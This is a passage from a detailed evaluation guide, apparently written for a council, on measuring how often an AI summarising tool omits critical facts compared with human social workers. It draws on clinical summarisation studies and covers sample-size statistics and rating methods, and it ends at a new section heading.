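The main criticism is that this was a before-and-after study. Every hospital adopted I-PASS, so other changes over the same period, or the staff's awareness that researchers were watching, could account for some of the improvement. The nurses who searched for errors also knew whether the programme had started. However, the two physicians who classified each incident did not know, and the rate of harm that no handoff could have prevented hardly changed (3.0 events per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after). Better care overall, or a less thorough search for incidents,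 would probably have lowered that rate too.

Other results complicate the claim that fuller handoffs prevent errors. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant fall in errors, although their handoffs had also improved. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, did not fall significantly. Because the hospitals adopted the whole programme at once, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from including more information and how much from other parts, such as repeating it back.

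Jorro-Barón and colleagues later ran a stronger test at six children's intensive care units in Argentina, which switched to I-PASS at different times, in random order. Handoffs improved, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 days both with and without the programme. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.74 to 1.34, so the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of about a third. In the wider review by Allen-Dicker and colleagues, harm to patients fell significantly in 3 of the 16 studies that measured it, and medical errors fell significantly in 3 of 7. Many of these studies were small and could have missed a real effect.

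Structure reliably makes human summaries more complete, but whether patients benefit is less certain. The council should not assume that a tool with higher coverage will lead to better decisions, which is why some decisions should be tested directly.

### Counselling, families and social circumstances

For vulnerable people, the important details are often social, such as who is at home, what the daughter is worried about, and whether anyone explained the new tablets. The figure of 90% or more for missing counselling suggests that people leave out this kind of detail very often. The studies above contain little other evidence about it, mainly because they did not measure it.

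Smith and colleagues report five types of missing information: laboratory results, letters, X-rays and scans, history and examination, and medications. Social circumstances might come under the history or a letter, but they have no category of their own. The nine written items in the I-PASS study were illness severity, a patient summary, a to-do list, contingency plans, allergies, resuscitation status, medications, laboratory results and vital signs. A handoff could include all nine without mentioning that a child's mother cannot read the medicine label.

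It is not clear whether human writers or models leave out more social details. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told the medical news outlet Federal Practitioner that ambient scribes systematically underrepresent concerns that patients raise in passing. This is an expert's judgement, with no comparable figure for clinicians. The council can get figures for both by putting social facts on its lists and counting how many appear in the human summaries and in the tool's.

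### Comparing people and models directly

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024; published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025) provides the most informative comparison. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco had GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2023, write the narrative part of the discharge summary for each of 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Two hospital physicians, who weren't told which narrative was which, separately checked the model's and the original physician's against all the earlier notes from the stay. A third person merged their findings into one list of errors per narrative.

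| Average per narrative | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model omitted about twice as much as the physicians did, but the reviewers gave them similar overall ratings. The model scored 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians 3.77, a difference that chance could easily produce. The reviewers found the model's narratives less comprehensive but more concise and more coherent. A council that asked its staff only which summaries they preferred would probably have missed the difference in omissions.

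Reviewers scored each error from 0 to 7 for potential harm, with 4 meaning potential for permanent harm. The model's 100 narratives contained about 175 omissions and the physicians' contained 86, but each set had five omissions that scored at least 4. The model also made one error of another kind that scored 4 or more, and the physicians made none. The model's extra omissions were mostly less serious, although counts as small as five could easily have come out differently.

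The hallucination figures show a problem with comparing any model's summaries to human ones. A physician who treated the patient may include details that nobody wrote in the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes will count them as invented. Williams and colleagues suggest this is one reason the physicians did no better than the model on hallucinations.

They also excluded stays with more than about 31,000 word fragments of notes, because the model version available when they chose the cases could not read more. This left out the longest records, where a summary has to drop the most. Current models are several generations newer and can read far longer records, so the two-to-one ratio may no longer hold.

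Length could explain part of the ratio, since a shorter text has less room for facts. It may also have affected a larger comparison, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), in which clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words, against 204 for the physicians', and were rated less complete (a median of 4.5 out of 5, against 5.0).

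These clinicians did not have the patients' full records. They could notice that a summary lacked a treatment plan, or that one version mentioned something the other did not, but they could not tell when both versions left out the same fact. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also read summaries without the record. The ratings are therefore a reasonable measure of how complete a summary seems to its reader, but not of how much it omits.

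*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when the model and the doctors were set the same length. Seven British family doctors invented 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record were then given the same instruction to summarise it in about 100 words. Raters judged the model's summaries less likely to omit important information, but found more padding in them. They agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of ratings for the doctors but only 40.5% for the model.

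This comparison had weak blinding. Raters correctly identified the author in 89.8% of cases, so any prejudice for or against models could have affected their scores. The raters were also the seven doctors who had written the records and human summaries, although none rated a case they had worked on.

In the broadest test of commercial products, clinicians wrote better notes than AI scribes. The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US armed forces, gave recordings of five acted primary care visits to 11 ambient scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, for a total out of 50, without knowing who had written them. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the human notes scored higher in every case. The widest gap was for a patient with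 back pain, where Federal Practitioner gives averages of 43.8 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the scribes. Thoroughness was among the scribes' weakest qualities, and their notes were worse still when there was background noise or the speaker wore a mask.

The raters scored thoroughness without counting missing facts, so these figures cannot be converted into a number of omissions. The scale, a modified form of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, has also shown poor reliability. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Random disagreement like this makes the score of any single note close to meaningless, but it tends to blur differences between groups, so it is unlikely to have created a gap in all five cases.

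### Why a human summary cannot be the answer key

Using a professional's summary as the standard for judging a model's saves work, but it overlooks critical facts that the professional left out. Suppose a social worker's summary of Mrs Calder's record conveys four of her six critical facts: her arthritis, that she lives alone, the two falls and the bath. The tool's summary conveys five: the arthritis, the falls, the six hours on the floor, the bath and the pan.

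The tool's summary includes 5 of the 6 critical facts in the record (83%), and the social worker's includes 4 (67%). If the social worker's summary is used as the reference instead, the tool scores only 3 of 4 (75%), and the social worker scores 100% by definition. The tool then gets no credit for including the six hours on the floor and the pan, and a careless reviewer might even mark them as invented. If neither summary had mentioned the six hours, this second measure would not have counted the omission.

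Automatic scores that compare the wording of two summaries have the same fault. Williams and colleagues calculated several of them for each pair of narratives and found they correlated poorly with the reviewers' ratings. One score, which compares the general meaning of two texts, was high even when the narratives described different patients.

Researchers often test AI scribes against clinicians' notes from two public collections: PriMock57, which has British family doctors talking to actors, and ACI-Bench, which has American outpatient visits. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these notes against the consultation transcripts, under instructions not to penalise valid paraphrases. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

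The team found 1,030 discrepancies in the PriMock57 notes, and 574 of them (56%) were missing facts. The next largest group was plain errors, followed by cases where a note stated something uncertain as fact, such as when a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" was recorded as a definite diagnosis. The team graded 345 of the 1,030 as critical, or between six and seven per note. After repairs based on the fact lists, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check.

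The clinicians' notes may still have been adequate for care. A concise note can properly leave out much of a conversation, and the audit applied a stricter standard by testing whether facts from the transcript appeared in the note. But anyone who scores a model against these notes will penalise it for some facts it got right and overlook some it missed.

### Running the comparison

The council can make a fair comparison using the completed assessments, the tool's summaries of them and the graded fact lists it already has. It could choose 100 of the 200 records at random and ask social workers who have never met the people in them to write summaries. The social workers should have the same documents, instructions, template and word limit as the tool, and about as much time as they would get on a normal day. Without a time limit, the test would measure how well they summarise when they know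 their work will be checked.

Some of the files may already contain a social worker's summary. Such summaries show what officials read today, but the writer had usually met the person and could include facts from memory. If the council uses these summaries, it should count those facts separately and not as hallucinations.

Someone outside the rating team then puts all the summaries into the same font and layout and removes names, headings and other signs of who wrote them. Two raters mark each summary against the fact list, fact by fact. As in the test of decisions, no rater should see both summaries of the same record, and each should get about as many summaries written by people as by the tool. At the end, the raters guess whether a person or the tool wrote each summary. If they are right far more than half the time, as in the study by Shemtob and colleagues, the blinding has failed. Even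 then, marking whether "fell twice" appears leaves less room for prejudice than giving a score out of ten.

Suppose the 100 records contain 600 critical facts, with these results.

| | Tool conveys it | Tool omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social worker conveys it | 486 | 54 | 540 |
| Social worker omits it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 516 | 84 | 600 |

Of the 600 critical facts, the social workers' summaries omit 60 (10%) and the tool's omit 84 (14%). Replacing the social workers' summaries with the tool's would lose 54 critical facts that officials now receive and restore 30 that they don't. Another 30 are missing from both. If the tool and the social workers omitted facts independently, both would omit only about 8 of the same facts (60 × 84 / 600), so some facts seem to be hard for both to pick up. The council should reread those 30, because they may be in a part of the assessment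 form that nobody reads, or the rubric may overrate their importance.

The difference between 54 and 30 is weaker evidence than it looks, because facts from the same record are not independent and one bad summary can omit five at once. Comparing whole records is safer. Suppose the tool omitted more critical facts than the social worker in 32 records, fewer in 18, and the same number in 50. Ignoring the ties, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would occur by chance in about one test in 15, which is a reason to enlarge the sample before concluding that the tool is worse.

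If social workers will correct the tool's drafts before officials read them, the council should also test the corrected versions. The Veterans Health Administration compared only unedited drafts with human notes, although clinicians normally edit a scribe's draft before it goes into the chart. Marking the corrected summaries against the same lists would show how many of the 54 lost facts the social workers put back, and timing the corrections would show how long the work took.

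## Planning the sample from published omission rates

The council in the example chose 200 records. Whether that is enough depends on how precise an answer it needs and, to a lesser extent, on how often the tool omits something. Published omission rates for language models run from 3% to 61%, so the council cannot predict its own rate from them. These figures can still help the council choose a sample size and avoid comparing its result with a figure that measures something else.

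### Published rates

Much of the evidence concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and is now mainly of historical interest. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) covers notes of 25 acted consultations with British family doctors, produced under 18 different set-ups. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note for statements that the transcript did not support and for relevant transcript sentences that the note left out. The work is vendor-affiliated, and the first prompts came from the researchers' own product.

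In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarised the notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, and two emergency doctors in training compared each summary with its note. Williams also led the comparison of discharge summaries described earlier. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried the summariser built into Epic, a hospital record system, and commented on 147 summaries of recent patients' notes.

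Two other studies tested commercial ambient scribes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians to rate a scribe's drafts of their own notes. The newest figures come from Fox and colleagues' August 2026 census. They ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes, none of which was their own product.

| Study | Model or product | What the researchers counted | Result |
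|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Sentences | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences omitted (3.45%); 191 of 12,999 note sentences hallucinated (1.47%) |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Summaries | 47% omitted something relevant; 42% contained a hallucination |
| Kahl and colleagues | Epic's tool with GPT-4, March 2023 version, tested August–September 2024 | Physicians' comments | 46 about missing information; 5 about hallucinations |
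| Taylor and colleagues | A scribe, July–August 2024 | Notes, rated by their own physicians | 18% of 356 had an accidental omission |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes, June and August 2026 | Notes, checked by models | 31.3% of 565 had a confirmed error of some kind; 15.4% had a confirmed omission |

The 3.45% and the 47% come from the same version of GPT-4. Much of the gap arises because the 3.45% is a share of sentences and the 47% is a share of summaries. The notes that Asgari and colleagues checked omitted an average of 3.8 relevant sentences each, so the share of notes with at least one omission was probably no lower than 47%.

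Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a larger share of hallucinations (44%) than omissions (16.7%) were "major", meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, found the same pattern when they played eight acted consultations to seven scribes. Doctors rated 5.3% of the omissions as severe, compared with 18.8% of the hallucinations, yet omissions made up 60% of all severe errors.

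Most omissions in the emergency summaries also had little potential for harm, with an average score of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 7. Two omissions scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke procedure, and another left out the patient's measured eye pressure.

The counts from Kahl and colleagues are of physicians' comments. Physicians commented on whatever they noticed, and one summary could receive several comments, so the counts are not error rates, and dividing 46 by 147 does not give the share of summaries with an omission. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, chiefly that the tool could handle only 8,192 word fragments at a time. In one case it could fit only two of the patient's notes. This cause of omissions should be rarer with current models.

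The census figure of 31.3% covers every kind of error, including invented names and dates, so it should not be used as an omission rate in comparisons. The omission figure is 15.4%. Some of the missing facts would also matter outside medicine. For example, one doctor told a patient not to go to work until the problem was sorted out. The plan in the scribe's note left this out, although an official deciding on sickness benefit might need it.

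All of these studies used medical material, and most of it was short. None measured how much a model leaves out of a social care assessment or a child protection file.

### How the standard and the search change the rate

The standard that reviewers apply can change a rate substantially. The 9.3% and 79.0% mentioned earlier come from an experiment on 115 notes from the census, in which Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing instruction. The strict instruction told the model to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The lenient instruction told it to uphold the error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, however minor. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% under the strict instruction to 96.5% under the lenient one. A model from another company found errors in 54.8% of the notes under the strict instruction.

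Under the strict standard, two models and a tiebreaker upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications in the full census but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can settle whether a note invented a medicine by searching the transcript, but deciding whether the note should have included a fact requires judgement, which is easier to dispute. The lower rate for omissions helps to explain why they made up 23.1% of the errors in the census but 83.8% of those that Draper and colleagues found.

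Neither end of the range is the true rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 suspected errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine, which suggests that the census undercounts. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in total, so they may have tended to agree that a suspected error was real. The council can best protect itself by writing down its standard before the test and publishing it with the result.

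That standard should cover facts that appear in an unexpected place. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions from the census, the models had rejected 10 because the fact was elsewhere in the note. If Mrs Calder's falls appear only under "Social contacts", an official who reads the section on safety at home will miss them. The council could count such facts as conveyed, as missing, or in a category of their own, as long as it does the same for every summary.

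*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) gives a different argument for discounting omissions. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions. Physicians had left the same item out of 21 of the 36 matching notes they wrote by hand, and the researchers took this as a sign that the items mattered little. That inference is risky because people also regularly leave out things that matter, such as pending tests and counselling.

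The number of omissions found also depends on how thorough the search is. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used two automatic methods to look for omissions in the same 25 summaries of hospital stays, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than GPT-4. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions per summary from each method. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary from one method and 3.3 from the other. This difference came from the search method, so a count of confirmed omissions is a minimum. The 18% in the study by Taylor and colleagues is also a minimum, since a busy physician rating a draft may forget the same details that the scribe left out.

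The instructions given to the summarising model also affect how much it omits. In one series of experiments, Asgari and colleagues reduced major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to 0 by rewriting the prompt. Having GPT-4 list the facts before writing the note produced 47 major omissions, compared with 24 from a structured prompt without this step. They refined the prompts on the same 25 consultations they used to measure the results, so the zero is probably too optimistic. For the same reason, the council should keep its test records away from the supplier. It should also repeat the test if the supplier changes the prompt or the model.

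### Compression

Omission rates also seem to depend on how much a model has to shorten a text. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on flagging errors in medical summaries, gives figures for five kinds of text. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, wrote the summaries, and GPT-5 identified the omissions.

| Text | Source sentences per summary sentence | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
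| Radiology findings | 1.6 | 9.3% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 1.8 | 11.4% |
| Hospital discharge notes | 6.7 | 48.6% |
| All the notes from a hospital stay | 10.0 | 61.0% |
| Biomedical research articles | 12.9 | 43.5% |

Bedi and colleagues describe these rates as "per sentence", but judging by their other counts, they divided by the number of important sentences only. In a sample of the discharge notes, GPT-5 marked 574 of 1,808 sentences as important and found that 279 of the 574 were missing from the summary. Those 279 are 48.6% of the important sentences, which matches the table, but only 15.4% of all sentences.

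The same check reconciles two studies that appear to conflict. In a sample of the conversations, 27 of the 183 important sentences were missing, or 15%. As a share of all 826 sentences, that is 3.3%, almost the same as the 3.45% that Asgari and colleagues reported for consultations, which is also a share of every sentence, including the greetings.

The table suggests that omissions become much more common when a model has to shorten a text heavily. It does not prove that compression is the cause, because the five kinds of text differ in other ways, and the most compressed kind did not have the highest rate. Sentences are also an imperfect unit for counting omissions, because about 20% of the sentences in the hospital-stay notes repeated earlier text, so one missing fact could count several times. The council's fact lists avoid this by merging duplicates.

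There is some evidence against a simple effect of summary length on errors. Draper and colleagues found no significant link between the length of a scribe's summary and its number of errors. In the emergency study, GPT-3.5, an earlier model, wrote longer summaries than GPT-4 (a median of 370 words, against 235) but omitted something relevant slightly more often, in 50% of cases. A better model can evidently use fewer words without omitting more. But the sources were short: consultations averaged seven minutes and emergency notes were about 800 words. Neither study shows what happens when a model summarises a 300-page file.

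The council should therefore test the tool on records as long as those its officials will give it, and report the results separately for short and long records. A good result on 200 visits like Mrs Calder's would be weak evidence of how well the tool summarises ten years of a family's case notes. Leaving out the longest files because they are slow to check would remove the cases where omissions are probably most common.

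### Three rates from one test

Suppose the supplier has rewritten the tool's instructions since the comparison with social workers, and the council runs the new version on its 200 records. The raters find 1,500 facts missing, of which 60 are critical. Of the 200 summaries, 38 lack one critical fact, eight lack two and two lack three.

| What the council counts | Missing or affected | Total | Rate |
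|---|---|---|---|
| All listed facts | 1,500 | 6,000 | 25% |
| Critical facts | 60 | 1,200 | 5% |
| Summaries that lack a critical fact | 48 | 200 | 24% |

All three rates are correct. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the tool conveys 95% of critical facts, even though 24% of applicants have a summary with a critical fact missing. An official makes one decision from each summary, so the 24% is the best guide to how many people the omissions might affect.

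The share of summaries missing a critical fact (24%) can't be calculated from the share of critical facts omitted (5%), because it depends on how the omissions are spread across summaries. The council's 60 missing facts would have affected only 5% of summaries if ten summaries had each lost all six of their critical facts, but 30% if 60 summaries had lost one each.

The proportion of summaries that omit at least one critical fact also depends on how many facts the council grades as critical. If a tool drops each critical fact with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, a summary of a record with six critical facts has a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of omitting at least one. With 12 critical facts, the chance is 46%. A council whose rubric grades more facts as critical would therefore report a higher rate for the same tool.

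### How many records to check

A different random sample of 200 assessments would have produced a somewhat different figure from 24%. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Wilson's formula works well for proportions, including small ones. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of summaries and z = 1.96, the limits are

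[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 48 of 200, the interval runs from about 19% to 30%. The table shows how it would narrow if the council checked more records and the observed rate stayed at 24%.

| Records | Summaries lacking a critical fact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 14% to 37% |
| 100 | 24 | 17% to 33% |
| 200 | 48 | 19% to 30% |
| 400 | 96 | 20% to 28% |
| 800 | 192 | 21% to 27% |

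Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many records, so the council should decide what omission rate it would accept before paying for more. If it would reject any tool that omits a critical fact in more than 15% of summaries, 200 records are enough to reject this one, because the whole interval lies above 15%. If its limit is 20%, 200 records are inconclusive, and even 400 would barely be enough.

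Before the test, the council can put a published rate into a simpler formula. To estimate a rate to within a margin of e on either side, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 196 records if the true rate is 15%, as for omissions in the census, and 383 if it is 47%, as in the emergency summaries. The maximum is 385, at a rate of 50%. A council that distrusts all the published rates can therefore plan for 385 records, which is enough for this margin whatever the true rate is.

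Comparing two tools takes more records than measuring one. Fox and colleagues found that 115 notes gave an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, and warned that a test of this size will not distinguish between two products whose rates are ten points apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 24% and 14%, the council would need about 240 records for each tool. Running both tools on the same records usually reduces this number.

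Reviewers' time limits how large the sample can be. In a small trial by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians took about 11 minutes to compare a medical text with its summary, mark what was missing and edit the summary. At that speed, two raters who each reviewed 200 records would need about 75 hours in total, and more if the files were large. Writing the fact lists would take additional time.

### When the test finds no failures

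Suppose the council is especially worried about summaries that omit a threat to someone's life, and finds no such omission in 300 records that contain one. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding no failures in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

If the council finds no failures in 300 records, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about 1%. At that limit, failures could still affect up to 20 people if 2,000 such records passed through the tool. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the council would need 3,000 records without a failure.

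The rule is a useful check on impressive results from small tests. Asgari and colleagues found no major omissions in 25 notes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 11% of notes. The rate for new consultations could be higher still, because the prompts had been refined on the ones tested. For the same reason that 25 notes leave this much uncertainty, the method used by Bedi and colleagues needs at least 19 documents to guarantee a miss rate of 15% or less (0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05).

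The rule also assumes that the raters notice every omission. If they detect only 75% of omissions, finding none in 300 records is equivalent to finding none in 225 with perfect raters, and the upper limit rises to 1.3%.

### Facts from the same record

Because facts from the same record are not independent, the council's 1,200 critical facts are not 1,200 separate tests of the tool. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

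1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of facts per record and ρ measures how far facts from the same record share the same fate. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if a summary always keeps or loses them all together. In the council's results, ρ for critical facts is about 0.05. With six facts per record, the design effect is about 1.25, so the 1,200 facts are worth about 960 independent ones. If ρ were the same for all 30 facts, the design effect would be 2.45, and the 6,000 facts would be worth about 2,450. Checking more facts in the same records therefore adds less information than checking more records.

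In the census, the models upheld 10.5% of 5,898 suspected errors. Treating each suspected error as independent gives an interval of 9.7% to 11.3%. Allowing for correlation between those from the same consultation doubles the width, giving 8.9% to 12.1%.

The council can use a method called the bootstrap to calculate such an interval without estimating ρ. A program draws 200 records at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the facts in a record together and recalculates the omission rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. For the 60 missing critical facts, the interval would be roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. If the same 60 facts had been missing from only 20 summaries, three from each, it would be about 2.9% to 7.1%.

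The figure of 48 out of 200 summaries needs no such correction if each record concerns a different person and the council drew the records at random. If the sample includes several assessments of one person, or many by one social worker, the program should draw people or social workers instead of records.

### Rare but grave cases

A random sample contains few of the cases in which an omission could do the most damage. Suppose 5% of the council's assessments record suspected abuse or neglect. The council's sample of 200 records would include about 10 of these. If the summaries of four of them lacked a critical fact, the interval for the omission rate in such cases would run from 17% to 69%, which is too wide to be useful.

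The council can deliberately add more of these cases, which is called oversampling. It draws another 40 at random from its assessments that record suspected abuse or neglect, and finds that 16 of the summaries lack a critical fact. That brings the total to 20 of 50, or 40%, with an interval of 28% to 54%. Among the other 190 records, 44 summaries lack a critical fact, or 23%. The tool seems to do worse on the cases with the highest stakes, and the original sample had too few of them to show it.

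The council must not simply combine the two groups when it reports an overall rate. That would give 64 of 240, or 27%, because suspected abuse or neglect now accounts for 21% of the sample but still only 5% of real assessments. Weighting each group by its real share corrects this:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 23.2% = 24%

The council has to choose the extra cases from the records, before anyone sees the summaries. If it relies on a safeguarding flag in its case system, it will miss people whose social worker described bruises but never set the flag. Reading a random selection of unflagged records would show how common such cases are.

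## Checking each fact against the summary

The council's omission rates all depend on raters deciding, for each fact on a list, whether the summary conveys it. This is easy when the summary repeats the fact or never mentions the subject, but models often reword facts, merge them or make them vaguer. The council therefore needs written rules for scoring by hand, even if a program will do most of the checking, because the only way to test the program is to compare its scores with careful human ones.

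### Three labels

The rater gives each fact one of three labels. The table shows each label applied to the fact that Mrs Calder lay on the kitchen floor for six hours after her second fall.

| Label | Meaning | Example from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The summary gives the fact with every detail that matters to the decision | "After one fall she was on the floor for six hours." |
| Softened | The summary refers to the fact but loses a detail that matters | "After one fall she needed help to get up." |
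| Absent | A reader of the summary would not learn the fact | "She has had two falls." |

Before anyone reads a summary, whoever writes the list of critical facts should note which details of each fact the summary must keep. Here it might be enough to say that she was stuck on the floor for hours. "Several hours" would then count as stated and "some time" as softened, and the summary wouldn't need to mention the kitchen.

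Finer scales are unreliable. The Document Understanding Conference, a series of evaluations of summarising software, asked judges to estimate, in steps of 20 percentage points, how much of each point's meaning a summary expressed. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) cite a finding by Chin-Yew Lin and Eduard Hovy that people making such estimates agreed with their own earlier judgement only 82% of the time.

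A summary can also contradict a fact, for example by stating that Mrs Calder got up straight away. The rater should mark the six hours as absent and log the false statement separately as altered content. Otherwise the rater might count the fact as covered just because the summary mentions the fall.

The council should publish two rates: the share of critical facts that are absent, and the share that are either absent or softened. If 60 of its 1,200 critical facts are absent, as before, and another 48 are softened, the rates are 5% and 9%. Someone who thinks that "needed help to get up" is good enough can use the lower figure.

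### Paraphrase and inference

The summary can word a fact differently if it keeps the meaning. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a method for scoring news summaries, has raters mark information as present if the summary states it, implies it or allows a reader to infer it. For decisions about care, the council should count a fact as present only if any reader would conclude it from the summary alone.

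"A neighbour found her on the floor six hours after she fell" conveys the six hours. "Her daughter visits on Sundays" does not convey that Mrs Calder lives alone, since a son might live with her. "She washes at the sink" does not convey that she can't get in or out of the bath, since she might prefer the sink. A rater who has read the record already knows these two facts and may credit the summary with them, but an official who reads only the summary won't learn them.

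Shared wording can also make two different facts seem to match. Lin and colleagues' instructions for a model doing this task give the example of a sentence in a radiology report that mentions no complications from a scan. That sentence does not match a summary's statement that the whole hospital stay had no complications.

For every fact marked as stated or softened, the rater should copy out the words of the summary that convey it. If there are no such words, the rater should mark the fact as absent.

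### Two raters and an adjudicator

Two people should label each summary without seeing each other's work. A third person, who doesn't know who gave which label, then settles any disagreements.

Lin and colleagues had two clinicians judge whether 300 sentences from hospital notes were directly included in a summary, indirectly related to it or not related. The clinicians agreed on 81% of the sentences. Weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements between neighbouring labels less than those between the extremes, was 0.65. Of the 57 disagreements, 33 were between "not related" and "indirectly related", which is roughly the boundary between absent and softened. The council should concentrate its written examples on that boundary.

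Two raters can choose the same label and both be wrong. On 58 of the 300 sentences, both clinicians chose the same label and a language model chose another. A third reviewer, working blind, chose the model's label on 26 of them. The researchers selected these sentences because the model disagreed with the clinicians, so they were probably harder than most, and the error rate among all matching labels should be much lower. Even so, the council should send the third person a random sample of the facts on which its raters agreed.

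### Why faithfulness scores miss omissions

A program could save much of this work, but most programs that score summaries measure faithfulness, a form of precision that reflects whether the source supports what the summary says. Detecting omissions requires measuring recall, also called coverage.

precision = supported statements in the summary / all statements in the summary

recall = listed facts that the summary conveys / all listed facts

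Suppose a tool produces this summary of Mrs Calder's record:

> Mrs Calder said she was "managing fine". The flat was tidy.

The record supports both sentences, so precision is 100%. But the summary conveys only 2 of the 30 listed facts (7%) and none of the six critical ones. An official who read nothing else would probably refuse her support. If another tool wrote seven sentences that conveyed all six critical facts but wrongly added that her daughter visits every day, its precision would be 6 of 7 (86%). A benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) that measured only faithfulness would rank the useless two-sentence summary higher.

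Well-known metrics such as FactCC, QAFactEval and AlignScore have this limitation, according to Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*.

Researchers have also paid less attention to omissions than to hallucinations. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, describes a quick search of 2025 papers from two major language processing conferences. At one, 96 papers mentioned hallucination and none mentioned omission. At the other, 64 mentioned hallucination and one mentioned omission. The search exaggerates the neglect, because some researchers study the same problem under names such as "coverage", "completeness" or "comprehensiveness". One practical reason for the imbalance, according to Reiter, is that finding omissions requires knowing what the reader needs, which differs from one field to the next.

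### Content units

One way to measure recall is to take the important facts from summaries that people have written. In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced, several people summarise the same source. Annotators divide their summaries into content units, each no longer than a clause, and give each unit a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it. The score of a new summary is

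P = D / Max

where D is the total weight of its units and Max is the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach.

Suppose five social workers summarise Mrs Calder's record. All five mention the falls and that she lives alone. Four mention the arthritis, four the daughter's visits, three the bath and three the pan, but only one mentions the six hours on the floor. If the tool's summary conveys the falls, living alone, the arthritis and the daughter's visits, its total weight is 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 18. No other four units weigh more, so the summary gets a perfect score of 1 even though it omits three of the six critical facts.

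The Pyramid method measures how well a summariser selects content for a short summary, which makes it useful for comparing summarisers. It is poor at detecting serious omissions because it gives little weight to facts that most human summarisers leave out. It is also laborious, since in tests on 100-word news summaries each pyramid had to be built from at least five human summaries for its scores to be reliable.

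QAPyramid divides a single human summary into smaller pieces, each written as a question and an answer. From "British firm developed the vaccine", for example, annotators would write one question about who developed something and another about what they developed. A new summary's score is the proportion of these answers it contains. In 21% of cases, a summary contained some but not all of the answers attached to a verb. Three raters judged whether each answer was present, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

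The method still gives no credit for facts that the writer of the human summary left out. The council can avoid this by applying the same fine division to the facts in its records. It also has to control for length, because a summary that copied out the whole source would get full marks. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the score by

exp(min(0, (1 − L/R) / 6))

where L is the summary's length without repeated text and R is the length of the human summary. A summary twice as long as the human one keeps about 85% of its score. For the council, it is simpler to set a word limit and report length beside coverage, since a combined score would hide whether a tool had omitted facts or merely used too many words.

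### Questions generated from the record

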